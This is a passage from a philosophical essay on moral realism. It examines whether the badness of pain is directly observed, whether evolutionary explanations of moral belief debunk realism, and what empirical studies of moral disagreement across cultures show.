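People can introspect only their own pains. Sinhababu extends the argument to other people by pointing out that if a stranger had exactly the same experience, it would have the same felt qualities. This is surely right, but an egoist can agree that a stranger's toothache feels just like hers and still deny that it gives her any reason to help. Sinhababu's analysis of goodness doesn't rule out her position, because he deliberately leaves reasons and motivation out of the analysis.

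Hewitt thinks the feeling of pain itself counts against the egoist. In her view, people in pain feel that something is happening that ought not to be, and that anyone who can help ought to, other things being equal. The feeling is too simple to refer to any particular person, so its badness gives a reason to anyone who can prevent it. She admits that introspection may lead others to different conclusions, perhaps because of the theories they already hold.

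The feeling of pain may also be too simple to be the source of beliefs about what other people ought to do. Hewitt points out that newborns seem to feel pain before they understand cause and effect. A newborn presumably has no idea that anyone ought to do anything. If an adult with the same feeling believes that strangers ought to help her, she probably didn't get that belief from the feeling alone. Hewitt can answer that the adult also knows something about causes. But a bystander who knows how to help, because he knows that aspirin would stop a headache, can't conclude from that alone that there is a reason to help.

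Another of Hewitt's arguments draws on Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. Parfit held that a person's existence over time consists only in connections between experiences and other more particular facts, with no separate self that has the experiences. If so, it is hard to say why next year's toothache should give a reason only to the person who will have it. This is a serious problem for egoists, but less of a problem for someone who thinks that all reasons depend on what people care about, since she never claimed that the sufferer's identity was what mattered. The argument also depends on a view about what persons are, so people do not directly observe its conclusion when they feel pain.

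### Street's objection

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, best known for its evolutionary argument against realism, Street (2006) also argues that pain is bad because of the sufferer's attitude to it. She considers only whether pain gives the sufferer a reason to stop it, but she thinks that if realists are wrong about that, they are also wrong about the reasons it gives others.

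Street asks realists whether a sensation has to bother someone to count as pain. If they say it doesn't, then a patient with a broken leg could be in pain even after taking a drug that made him enjoy the sensation. He would have other reasons to let the leg heal, such as wanting to walk, but it is hard to believe that a sensation he enjoys gives him a reason to get rid of it.

Realists could instead say that a sensation is a pain only if the creature that has it is moved to avoid it or is distressed by it. This is more plausible, and it doesn't require reflection, so a bear can be in pain. But Street argues that the sensation is then bad at least partly because of an evaluative attitude. She compares the word "pain" to the phrase "Juliet's beloved", which refers to Romeo and not to Juliet's love, even though he would not be her beloved without that love.

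Hewitt agrees with Street that pain has two parts, but argues that the second part is itself a feeling, which is bad whatever the sufferer thinks about it. On her view, the drug removes this bad feeling and leaves a harmless sensation, so she doesn't have to conclude that the patient should want to lose a sensation he enjoys. However, the second part may just be what it feels like to dislike something, in which case Hewitt has described how Street's attitude feels.

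Realists can also accept Street's account of pain and deny that it refutes realism, since they need only the fundamental moral truths to be stance-independent. One of these might be that it is bad for any creature to have a sensation it hates. The badness of a particular migraine would then depend on the sufferer's attitude, but this fundamental truth would not.

I think this reply answers Street's objection to realism, but it leaves little of the claim that we directly observe the badness of pain. The woman with the migraine can observe that she hates the sensation, but not that hated sensations are bad independently of every stance.

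A constructivist can agree that a person in pain hates it, and say that the pain is bad because her wish to be rid of it would survive careful reflection. Constructivists and realists could disagree about an ascetic who hates being whipped but sincerely thinks his suffering is not bad. If his opinion survived ideal reflection, some constructivists would say he was right, while a realist could say he was still mistaken. His introspection would be the same whether he was right or mistaken.

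### Patients who feel pain but do not mind it

In 1928, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient who could tell sharp objects from blunt ones but hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. Neurologists call this condition pain asymbolia. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, there are only about 30 reported cases. Six come from a 1988 study by Marcelo Berthier and colleagues. These patients recognised painful stimuli but did not withdraw from them or show normal distress, and five did not react to verbal threats either.

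Drugs and surgery can have similar effects. Hewitt reports that people on morphine often say the pain is still there but they no longer care about it. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, cites brain scans in which low doses of opioids reduced activity in regions associated with distress without altering the sensory side of pain. He also describes lobotomy patients who said their pain was as intense as before but no longer troubled them. Their automatic reactions to harmful stimuli were intact or even exaggerated, which is further evidence that distress and avoidance are different.

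The anatomy is less clear. Many researchers have linked the distress of pain to the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, and a 2025 review, *Pain Perception and Modulation*, still lists asymbolia as a possible result of damage to the insula. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a man called Roger, who had lost 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate and his entire amygdala to encephalitis. When the researchers put his hand in water at 0 °C on four occasions, he cried out, rated the pain at or near the maximum, and pulled his hand out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men.

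Roger's brain may have reorganised in the decades since his illness, but those regions cannot be necessary for suffering. Feinstein and colleagues add that nobody had replicated the finding of asymbolia after insula damage, and that most early studies of surgery for pain were poorly controlled. These are reasons for caution about where distress arises in the brain, but not strong reasons to doubt that sensation and distress can separate, since the reports from patients on morphine do not depend on any theory about the insula.

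Philosophers draw different conclusions from such patients. Richard Hall argued that if the sensation can remain after the negative reaction has gone, pain is not bad in itself. Street thinks the cases support her division of pain into a sensation and a reaction, and would say that a sensation that no longer bothers the patient is no longer a pain. Hewitt says that the patient has lost the felt quality of badness. All three expect patients to say that they feel something but do not mind it, so these reports barely help us choose between their views. The reports do count against the view that the bare sensation is bad whether or not it bothers the person.

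Colin Klein has suggested another interpretation, that asymbolia resembles depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel detached from their own experiences. One depersonalised patient said that a pain felt "as if it were somebody else's". Gerrans combines this with the usual account. He thinks that damage to the posterior insula stops the brain from treating signals of injury as belonging to the self, so they never become distressing. If Gerrans is right, Hewitt can still say that the bad feeling is missing. But if some patients felt the full unpleasantness of a pain and were indifferent only because it did not seem to be theirs, this would count against her claim that the feeling is experienced as a reason for anyone to act.

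### Which findings would help?

Feinstein and colleagues asked Roger to rate the intensity and the unpleasantness of his pain separately, explaining that a radio can be loud without being disturbing. Researchers could also ask patients on morphine whether they want the sensation to stop and whether anything about it still seems bad.

Patients who had no wish for the sensation to stop but insisted that it was as awful as ever would support Hewitt's view that felt badness is separate from dislike. Researchers would have to check that these patients were not merely describing the sensation's intensity or remembering how they used to feel about it. If unpleasantness and apparent badness always faded along with the wish for the sensation to stop, Street's account would look better, because it would explain the pattern without treating felt badness as a further quality. Patients who found a sensation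 fully unpleasant but, after careful thought, saw nothing bad about it would be a problem for Hewitt and Sinhababu.

An error theorist could accept any of these results. She expects people in agony to be convinced that their agony is bad, because creatures indifferent to injury would have left few descendants. Even the result most favourable to Hewitt would show only that pain has a distinctive quality that people naturally call bad. That would make naturalist realism somewhat more credible by showing what moral facts might consist in and how people could detect them. But a likelihood ratio far above 1 would require some reason to expect people in agony to be less convinced that it is bad if error theory were true.

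## Does the evolution of moral belief count against realism?

Hating injury helps an animal survive, and so do many other attitudes that people share. Nearly everyone thinks that their own survival matters, that parents owe more to their children than to strangers, and that favors should be returned. A biologist who had never met a human could have predicted much of this. Some philosophers conclude from this that moral beliefs are no guide to stance-independent moral truths, and some go further and conclude that there are no such truths. Arguments that try to discredit a belief by explaining its origin are called debunking arguments.

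### Street's dilemma

Street aims her evolutionary argument at realism about value in general, which includes morality. It has roughly these steps:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Either this influence is related to stance-independent truths about value, or it isn't.
3. If it isn't, most of people's value judgements are probably wrong, since only a huge coincidence could have made them right.
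4. If it is, selection must have favoured ancestors who could detect those truths.
5. But there is a better scientific explanation of people's values, and the truths play no part in it.

To support the first step, Street compares common judgements with their opposites. People could have thought that they had reason to seek out dangers to their lives, or that altruists deserved punishment. Creatures with such values would have walked off cliffs and attacked their own young. Street says that widespread judgements of this kind would have been powerful evidence against her first step.

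She thinks our ancestors inherited simple tendencies to feel that a situation called for some response, as a bird may feel drawn to feed its chicks, rather than beliefs like "one ought to help those who help you". Culture and reflection then helped turn these tendencies into beliefs. If the tendencies had been very different, the beliefs would have been too. For example, male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered. If human beings had evolved more like lions, men might think they ought to kill their stepchildren.

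Street argues that if selection had nothing to do with moral truth, as some realists say, then letting it shape our moral beliefs is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. Realists might reply that people can reflect on their values and correct them. Street answers that people can only assess some of their values in the light of others. If selection distorted all the values they started with, they have no undistorted ones to use for the correction.

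The other option is to say that selection favoured people who could detect moral truths, which Street calls the tracking account. Her rival explanation, the adaptive link account, is that valuing certain things made our ancestors behave in ways that helped them leave more descendants. Those who thought they should care for their children tended to do so, and more of their children survived, whether or not the thought was true.

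Street thinks her explanation is simpler than the tracking account, because it doesn't need moral truths, and that it explains more clearly why the beliefs were useful. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but failing to notice a non-natural truth about its obligations carries no similar danger. Her account also covers beliefs that many realists reject. People tend to favour members of their own group, which probably helped their ancestors. The tracking account can attribute this tendency to people noticing a moral truth only if outsiders really do matter less.

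Some philosophers think the tracking account deserves more credit. *Rescuing tracking theories of morality* argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. Cofnas (2020) concludes in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* that gene-culture coevolution could have tracked mind-independent moral truths but probably did not.

Naturalist realists are in a better position here, because selection can make animals good at detecting natural facts. If acting rightly just is acting in ways that sustain cooperation, our ancestors had an obvious need to recognise it. Street replies that naturalists still have to work out which natural facts are the moral ones. They do this by consulting moral judgements, such as the judgement that Hitler was depraved, and selection has influenced those too. Philosophers who had evolved to be more like lions might identify rightness with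 a different natural property. A realist has to say that at most one species is correct, and it is hard to see how being able to tell which one would have helped anybody survive.

Constructivists avoid the dilemma because they hold that people's values explain the truths about value, rather than the reverse. Selection gave people their values, and the truths about value depend on which of those values would survive reflection, so it is no coincidence that the two largely agree.

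### Joyce's conclusion

Richard Joyce tells a similar evolutionary story but draws a different conclusion. *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout on his argument, reports his view that our ancestors first evolved to help their relatives. Biologists express the condition for this as Hamilton's rule, *rB* > *C*, where *B* is the benefit to the relative, *C* is the cost to the helper, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is a half, so selection favours helping a sibling if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Later, our ancestors also came to help unrelated individuals who were likely to return the favour, and to resent those who didn't.

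A desire to help would have produced much of this behaviour, but desires are unreliable because people get tired or distracted, or want something else more. Joyce thinks that believing one *must* help, whatever one wants, would have produced it more reliably, and that natural selection therefore disposed people to believe in moral obligations.

The usefulness of a belief, such as a belief about arithmetic, does not show that people would hold it whether or not it was true. Joyce therefore adds the premise that moral beliefs would have been just as useful if they had been false. He compares someone with moral beliefs to John, a paranoid man who would think Sally was out to get him whatever she did. Once we know this about John, his belief gives us no reason to think Sally is plotting against him.

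Joyce's main conclusion is that moral beliefs are unjustified, while Street concludes that realism is false. Joyce's evolutionary argument doesn't show that moral beliefs are probably false. For that, he needs an independent reason to think that moral demands are unlikely to exist. The handout points out that he gets it from a version of Harman's argument about explanation. If that argument works, error theorists don't need the evolutionary one.

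Joyce has since offered three independent arguments against moral facts, one of which is that moral intuitions are untrustworthy. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce’s Morality*, finds Joyce's reasons for distrusting them unpersuasive. Even good reasons would only undercut the support that intuitions give to moral facts.

### How far should confidence fall?

Yeo, in *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, works out how a debunking argument should affect someone's confidence in a moral claim. Suppose a woman initially gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that torturing babies would be wrong whatever stance anyone took towards it. She thinks the probability of her having the intuition that the claim is true would be 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. She has the intuition, so her confidence in the claim rises to 0.9. Then she hears an evolutionary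 explanation of why she has that intuition.

| What she concludes from the explanation | Probability of the intuition if the claim is true | Probability of the intuition if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Her new confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 |
| She could easily have lacked the intuition even if the claim were true | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.83 |
| She could easily have had it even if the claim were false | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
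| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

In the third row, for example, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so her new confidence is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 0.64. Yeo proves that, as long as she initially treated the intuition as evidence for the claim, making false alarms more likely always lowers her confidence more than making correct intuitions less likely by the same amount.

If moral truth had no influence on evolution, the last row applies. The two probabilities must be equal, though they need not be 0.5. Both might be 0.95, if any intelligent social animal would have the intuition, or 0.05, if humans have it through a historical accident. Debunkers sometimes stress how inevitable moral beliefs were and sometimes how easily they could have been different, but in either case her confidence returns to 0.5.

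Her confidence does not fall any lower, because that would require her to be more likely to have the intuition if the claim were false than if it were true. Probabilities of 0.3 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false would reduce her confidence to 0.27, but Yeo knows of no actual intuition like this. Selection that was merely unaffected by moral truth would not produce one, since it would have to favour moral mistakes as such.

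How much confidence she loses also depends on how much she had relied on the intuition. With the more cautious likelihood ratio of 1.4 used earlier for such intuitions, her confidence would have risen only from 0.5 to 0.58, so it could fall by at most 0.08. Someone who never treated intuitions as evidence would lose no confidence.

It would also be a mistake to discount the same evidence for realism twice. Yeo discusses an argument by O'Neill that if we already know from the immediate psychological causes of a belief whether it is reliable, we learn nothing more about its reliability from its distant evolutionary causes. Anyone persuaded by Harman that upbringing fully explains the passer-by's horror at the burning cat should already have stopped counting her horror as evidence. Schechter makes the related point that robust realists already accepted that moral facts had not caused their moral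 beliefs before they heard anything about evolution.

Street goes further by adding that it is far-fetched to suppose that most of our value judgements are wrong. If we take it as given that many of them are right, realism requires a coincidence and constructivism does not, which is a reason to prefer constructivism. But nobody has observed that most of our value judgements are right. Error theorists deny it, and a sceptical realist can say we don't know. Street's dilemma therefore counts against combining realism with the claim that we have widespread moral knowledge. It lowers the probability of realism itself only for people, probably many, who are more confident that they have moral knowledge than that moral truth is stance-independent.

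### Is survival good?

Enoch suggests that moral beliefs could correlate with moral truths even if moral facts cause nothing, much as a falling barometer is a sign of rain because low pressure causes both. Selection favours attitudes that promote survival. If survival is generally good, those attitudes will often be correct.

Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation. Yeo describes another, from Wielenberg, about the belief that one has rights. A creature needs a sophisticated mind to form this belief, and according to Wielenberg, any creature with such a mind has rights. So no creature can falsely believe that it has rights.

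Both explanations assume a moral truth. Schechter thinks this is legitimate, though it may seem like cheating when the reliability of moral beliefs is in question. The debunker claims that the realist's views do not fit together, and the realist can use any of those views to show that they do. Similarly, we explain why eyesight is reliable by assuming that there are physical objects that reflect light. Schechter is still dissatisfied with the third-factor explanations offered so far.

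One problem is that creatures with very different values could use the same method. A lion-like philosopher could say that it is good for a male to spread his own line, that selection favours attitudes that promote this, and that lions are therefore reliable judges of when to kill cubs. He and human philosophers would reject each other's first premises. If the method can vindicate both species' values, then its vindicating ours is not evidence that we are right.

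However, the method does not vindicate every moral belief. Selection favours helping relatives and allies, so a realist who starts from the premise that everyone's welfare matters equally will have to conclude that it gave people badly mistaken moral beliefs about strangers. Even on Enoch's own premise, evolved beliefs may match the moral truth only loosely. Yeo notes that defenders of third-factor explanations typically admit this, and suggests asking how close the match would have to be to justify people's confidence in their moral views.

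Third-factor explanations thus help someone who is already a realist explain how her moral beliefs could be knowledge. They give an error theorist no reason to change her mind, because she does not accept that survival is good independently of anyone's stance.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid assuming a moral truth by arguing that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a certain normative claim is true and the other side if it is false. Skarsaune concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge. This may well be right, but a realist who doesn't know whether the claim is true still doesn't know whether selection led her towards the truth or away from it.

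### Moral knowledge as a by-product

People can understand astrophysics even though this understanding did not help our ancestors have more children. Our ancestors evolved general abilities to reason and to investigate their surroundings, and their descendants used these to study the stars. Perhaps people discovered moral truths in the same way.

Street replies that the dilemma arises again for whatever ability supposedly produced moral knowledge as a by-product. If that ability had nothing to do with moral truth, it would be amazing if it happened to produce moral knowledge, just as it would be if the human eye were a side effect of selection for something else. If the ability did involve some basic grasp of moral truth, realists have to explain how our ancestors acquired that grasp.

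The comparison with the eye assumes that moral knowledge requires a specialised faculty, but a realist can reply that ordinary reasoning is enough. Reasoning can show someone that her moral views are inconsistent, or that she has no grounds for treating two similar people differently. But it also needs premises. Astronomers get theirs from observation, which sooner or later exposes a bad theory, for example when a planet it predicts isn't there. Moral reasoners have to start from what already seems valuable to them. Someone who thinks her own suffering matters can reason that other people's suffering matters too, but only if she also accepts that it makes no difference whose suffering it is.

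So general intelligence could explain how people reason from some moral truths to others, but not how they came to have true moral beliefs to start from, unless some moral truths are self-evident to any sufficiently intelligent creature.

### Clarke-Doane and the comparison with mathematics

Mathematicians face a similar problem. In 1973, Paul Benacerraf argued that knowing about something requires some causal contact with it, and that numbers cause nothing. Few philosophers now accept this requirement. As Schechter points out, a person can know that there will be a newspaper tomorrow, although tomorrow's newspaper has had no effects yet. Hartry Field dropped the requirement and asked instead why mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are so often true if numbers have no influence on mathematicians.

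Schechter thinks the moral version of Field's question is the most serious epistemic objection to robust realism. Any particular sequence of a hundred coin tosses is extremely improbable, but most sequences need no special explanation. A hundred heads in a row would need one, as would a sequence that spelled out the opening lines of *Hamlet* in Morse code. Schechter thinks the reliability of our moral beliefs, if they are reliable, also needs a special explanation. Leaving it unexplained counts against a theory, though other considerations might outweigh this.

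Justin Clarke-Doane thinks realists have much less to explain. On his view, as Schechter reports it, they only have to show that our moral beliefs are safe and sensitive. A belief is *safe* if the believer could not easily have been wrong about the matter, and *sensitive* if the believer would not have held it had it been false. Fundamental moral truths are necessary, meaning they could not have been false, so on the standard theory of counterfactual conditionals, belief in them is automatically sensitive. Such a belief could fail to be safe only if we could easily have believed something else, and evolution and history may explain why we could not.

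This makes the debunkers' evidence help the realist, since the more strongly selection favoured a true moral belief, the safer the belief is. But suppose a machine can print only the sentence "N is prime", where N is a certain hundred-digit number. If N is prime, the printout is both safe and sensitive in the relevant sense, yet someone who doesn't know whether N is prime would learn nothing from reading it. Similarly, Clarke-Doane's conditions may show that if our moral beliefs are true, we could not easily have been wrong, but they do not make our holding those beliefs evidence that they are true.

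Mathematical beliefs may have an advantage over moral ones here. If someone sees three wolves go into a wood and two come out, believing that three minus two is one helps her because there really is another wolf in the wood. Selection may therefore favour people who subtract correctly. It is less clear that this supports beliefs about numbers as abstract objects, because she could think "there is another wolf in there" without believing in abstract objects. Realists about numbers can still appeal to the indispensability of mathematics to science, an argument moral realists cannot use. Even if realists about numbers cannot explain why mathematical beliefs are reliable either, that does not give moral realists an explanation of why moral beliefs would be.

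### What could the history of moral belief show?

Street presents her evolutionary claims as speculative but thinks their outlines are fairly secure. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* disputes this, raising empirical and theoretical doubts about the hypotheses she and Joyce rely on. If morality turned out to owe little to natural selection, their arguments would lose a premise.

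This would not necessarily help realists much. Street says any scientific explanation of our values would serve her purpose if it covered enough of them and was better than the tracking account. Suppose that most moral beliefs come from parents, priests and schools, and that societies adopted whichever rules made them richer or better at war. People would still be no more likely to hold those beliefs if they were true.

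Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, argue that sweeping debunking arguments face a dilemma of their own. Either the influence they cite is not a main basis for the beliefs, or it does not make them unjustified. Evidence about particular beliefs would therefore be more useful than a general story. For example, researchers could ask people to judge cases in which kinship or group loyalty points one way and the reasons people give for their verdicts point the other. If verdicts followed kinship even after careful reflection, that would strengthen Street's claim that reflection cannot correct for selection. It would weaken her claim if reflection regularly led people from different backgrounds to the same conclusions, against the pull of both their evolved tendencies and their upbringing. (Some moral views have changed within a few generations, which is too fast for natural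 selection to be the explanation.)

Naturalist realists could hope for more direct evidence. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, describes recent work suggesting that the human moral sense evolved chiefly to promote cooperation in small groups. If people's moral judgements accurately identified the rules that sustain cooperation, and groups with more accurate judgements did better, some version of the tracking account would be good science. As with the findings about pain, though, an error theorist could accept this and still deny that anyone has a stance-independent obligation to cooperate.

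## Does moral disagreement count against realism?

Besides arguing that objective moral demands would be strange, Mackie argued for error theory from moral disagreement. Moral codes differ between societies and between centuries, and people within a society disagree too. He thought people's ways of life explain this better than the hypothesis that everyone perceives objective values but most people perceive them badly. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than living that way because they noticed it was right.

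Disagreement alone does not disprove moral realism, as Mackie accepted. Physicists disagree, but that does not mean there are no physical facts. But Mackie argued that scientists disagree because they are speculating from inadequate evidence, and that this is not a good explanation of why moral codes differ. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, adds that biologists who disagree usually agree about what kind of experiment would settle the matter. People arguing about ethics use thought experiments, analogies and appeals to empathy, but they do not agree on how much each should count.

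Philosophers often read Mackie's argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which the best explanation of why moral codes vary implies that there are no moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) raises the problem that Mackie's explanation is neutral about whether moral facts exist. For example, monogamy could be right even if everyone who approved of it did so out of habit.

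The variety could still be evidence against realism if realism would make it less likely. That argument requires the assumption that people can detect moral facts. David Wiggins proposed that if something is true, people will tend to agree about it in favourable circumstances. A realist who accepts this should expect less disagreement than an error theorist does, at least among people who are well placed to judge. A realist can reject Wiggins's proposal and say that moral facts are beyond our reach, but Russ Shafer-Landau, himself a realist, thought this position had "about zero appeal".

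Disagreement can even help realists slightly. According to the crudest kind of relativism, when Jane says that eating meat is wrong, she means only that she disapproves of it, and when Eric denies it, he means only that he doesn't. Both statements could then be true, yet Jane and Eric plainly disagree. But expressivists can explain the disagreement as a clash of attitudes, so it counts against only one of realism's rivals.

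### Explaining disagreement away

A moral disagreement is the biggest problem for realists when it would persist even if both sides knew the relevant non-moral facts, reasoned well and had nothing to gain. Philosophers call such disagreements "radical" or "fundamental". Realists usually reply that few real disagreements are like this, and that the rest can be explained by ignorance of the facts, poor reasoning or self-interest.

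Some disagreements are only apparent. A society on the edge of starvation may permit infanticide while a rich one forbids it, even though both accept that killing is permissible only in extreme circumstances. Other disagreements depend on non-moral facts. Two people may disagree about the death penalty because one thinks it deters murderers and the other doesn't. People also resist moral views that condemn what they want to do, which may help explain why there is more disagreement in ethics than in chemistry, where the people arguing usually have less at stake.

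Realists can also say that some moral questions have no determinate answer, perhaps because words like "person" are vague. But careful thinkers ought to notice when a question has no determinate answer and stop being confident about it. Philosophers who have studied the most contested questions for decades often remain confident in opposing answers.

Each of these explanations is plausible for some disagreements. But if a realist concludes that someone must be biased *because* they disagree, then no disagreement could count against realism. The explanation needs evidence other than the disagreement itself. For example, if people who disagreed about the death penalty came to agree after seeing the same figures on deterrence, this would show that their dispute had been about deterrence.

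### Honour in the American South

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias looked for actual disagreements that are hard to explain away. Their main example comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who studied attitudes to violence among white, non-Hispanic Americans. Nisbett and Cohen think that the South has a "culture of honour", in which a man who lets an insult pass loses his reputation. They trace it to settlers from the fringes of Britain, who had lived by herding. Animals are easy to steal, and where there was no effective law, a herder was safer if people expected him to retaliate.

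In surveys, white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts, but they did not favour violence in general. Southern white men were more likely to approve of a man who punched a drunken stranger for bumping into him and his wife, though they were no more likely to agree that many people learn only through violence.

In *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen also describe sending employers letters from a fictitious job applicant, an experiment detailed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*. The applicant was a hardworking 27-year-old from Michigan with one conviction. In one version, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. The researchers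 sent hundreds of letters and assessed 112 replies. Southern employers were significantly more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief.

The laboratory experiments are better known. Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, recruited white male students at the University of Michigan. As a student walked down a narrow corridor, a man working for the researchers bumped into him and called him an "asshole". The control group was not insulted. In the first experiment, 83 students then completed a story in which a man keeps making passes at another man's fiancée. In the second, with 173 students, the researchers tested saliva for cortisol, which rises with stress, and testosterone, which is associated with aggression.

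| Group | Ended the story with violence or a threat of it | Average rise in cortisol | Average rise in testosterone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southerners, insulted | 75% | 79% | 12% |
| Southerners, not insulted | 20% | 42% | 4% |
| Northerners, insulted | 41% | 33% | 6% |
| Northerners, not insulted | 55% | 39% | 4% |

There are reasons to doubt these results. Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019) points out that the hormone results were only just statistically significant and that the experiments had apparently never been replicated. The insult also had no detectable effect on several other measures, including whether students completed word fragments to make hostile words. On the other hand, the southern students came from well-off families and had chosen to study in the North, so Cohen and colleagues expected them to differ less from northerners than most southerners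 would.

A bigger problem for the argument against realism is that a rise in testosterone is not a moral judgement, and even a pacifist's might rise. The employers' letters are more relevant, but Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, questioned whether this research shows a disagreement about what is permissible. Southerners may just be more willing to forgive. One southern employer told the applicant that the killing was "just an unfortunate incident", which is not how people usually describe something they think was right. The surveys asked whether violence was justified, so they are the best evidence here of a moral disagreement.

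Doris and Plakias argue that the usual ways of explaining away moral disagreement don't work in this case. Northerners and southerners agree about what counts as an insult. Being quick to fight does not obviously serve southerners' economic interests, and the employers had no personal stake in the applicant's quarrel. Nobody has shown that southerners reason worse than northerners.

This is a good case against the simplest explanations of the disagreement, but realists could offer others. Northerners and southerners might disagree about a nonmoral question, such as whether a man who ignores an insult will be attacked again. Realists could also appeal to the herding story. If people adopted a rule because it deterred cattle thieves, and their descendants still follow it when there are hardly any cattle to steal, the descendants may never have asked whether it still makes sense.

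### Framing an innocent man

Doris and Plakias's other main example is an unpublished study by Kaiping Peng and colleagues. Fitzpatrick's *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (2014) describes it without giving percentages. The researchers asked Chinese undergraduates and American undergraduates of European descent about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish someone at once, there will be a riot and many people will die. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man.

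The American students tended to say that this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say that it was right and that the townspeople were really responsible for the man's punishment. The two groups did not differ significantly in their answers to factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer and whether a riot would cause suffering. Self-interest is also an unlikely explanation for the disagreement, since none of the students lived in the imaginary town.

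Fitzpatrick replies that both groups seem to value individual liberty and social harmony. The Chinese students would hardly have blamed the townspeople if they had seen nothing wrong with punishing an innocent man. Mark Alfano claims more generally, according to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, that most moral disagreements between cultures arise because the cultures weigh shared values differently or because one side is ignorant of non-moral facts.

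But a disagreement about how to weigh two values is still a moral disagreement. If there is a stance-independent fact about whether the authorities should frame the man, at least one group is wrong, however much the groups have in common. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a dissertation at the University of Notre Dame, also rejects the idea that shared values make such disagreements less of a problem for realism. A realist could say that no weighting is correct, but would then have to accept that many moral questions people care about have no answer.

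Culture may not be the main issue, since utilitarians and Kantians in the same philosophy department disagree about cases like this one even though they have read the same books.

Other studies give clearer evidence that moral judgements differ between societies. Linda Abarbanell and Hauser found that rural Mayans in Chiapas, Mexico, did not judge harmful actions to be worse than failures to act that caused the same harm, whereas nearby urban Mayans and Western internet users did. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues compared ten societies, eight of them small and traditional. In some, including both Western ones, people's judgements depended heavily on whether the harm was intentional, while in others intention made little or no difference.

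In the 1950s, while living among the Hopi of the American south-west, Richard Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that did not stem from different non-moral beliefs. Hopi children tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds often died, and adults did not object. Brandt checked whether the Hopi thought birds felt no pain or were rewarded after death, and found that they believed neither. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had different basic attitudes. His evidence is unusually relevant because he asked about the non-moral beliefs that might have explained the disagreement.

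Fitzpatrick has a reply to all these cases. Psychologists increasingly think that most moral judgements are quick, automatic reactions, and that people absorb their society's norms without much thought. Many realists think that people discover moral truths by a slower method called reflective equilibrium, in which they revise their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. If hardly anyone in these studies had done this, we can't infer from their disagreements whether people who had done it would agree.

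This is a fair criticism of Doris and Plakias, but it gives no reason to expect agreement. People who start with different judgements could each make their views perfectly consistent and still disagree. It is also hard to tell when someone has reflected enough, so a realist could always say that more reflection would have helped.

### What people agree about

There is also evidence of widespread moral agreement. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse used ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies to study moral views of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property. They coded whether people in each society regarded the behaviour as morally good or bad, and found that people regarded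 it as good in 961 of 962 observations. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a sign of dominance.

The records mentioned most of the seven kinds of behaviour in most societies, but not all seven in every society. The coding also doesn't show how people rank these values when they conflict, or whom people count as part of their group, so a slaveholding society and an egalitarian one could both pass this test.

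In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) studied three cases in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one. People were most willing to divert the trolley onto a side track where it would kill one person. They were less willing to divert it onto a loop where one person's body would stop it, and least willing to push someone in front of it. This order was the same around the world, but countries differed considerably in how willing people were to make each sacrifice.

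Both realists and anti-realists would expect such widespread agreement. Realists can say that it arises because people detect moral facts. Anti-realists can point out that every society has to raise children, settle disputes and discourage theft, and that societies that failed to do so would not have lasted. Curry and colleagues explain the rules they studied as solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. Human beings also have similar brains and emotions, which may be enough to explain why nearly everyone finds pushing a man worse than diverting a trolley. The likelihood ratio for this kind of agreement is therefore close to 1.

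Agreement would be better evidence for realism if it concerned moral claims that neither helped groups survive nor appealed to common human emotions. (Minds that did not share our evolutionary history would provide another kind of test.)

### Would ideal reasoners agree?

Michael Smith and Derek Parfit both thought that people would largely agree about morality under ideal conditions. Smith pointed out that we already agree about a great deal and that moral argument has helped to settle disputes that once seemed hopeless. He thought the best explanation for this is that people are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but can be discovered by reasoning. Whether moral views really have converged over the centuries, and why, is partly a historical question.

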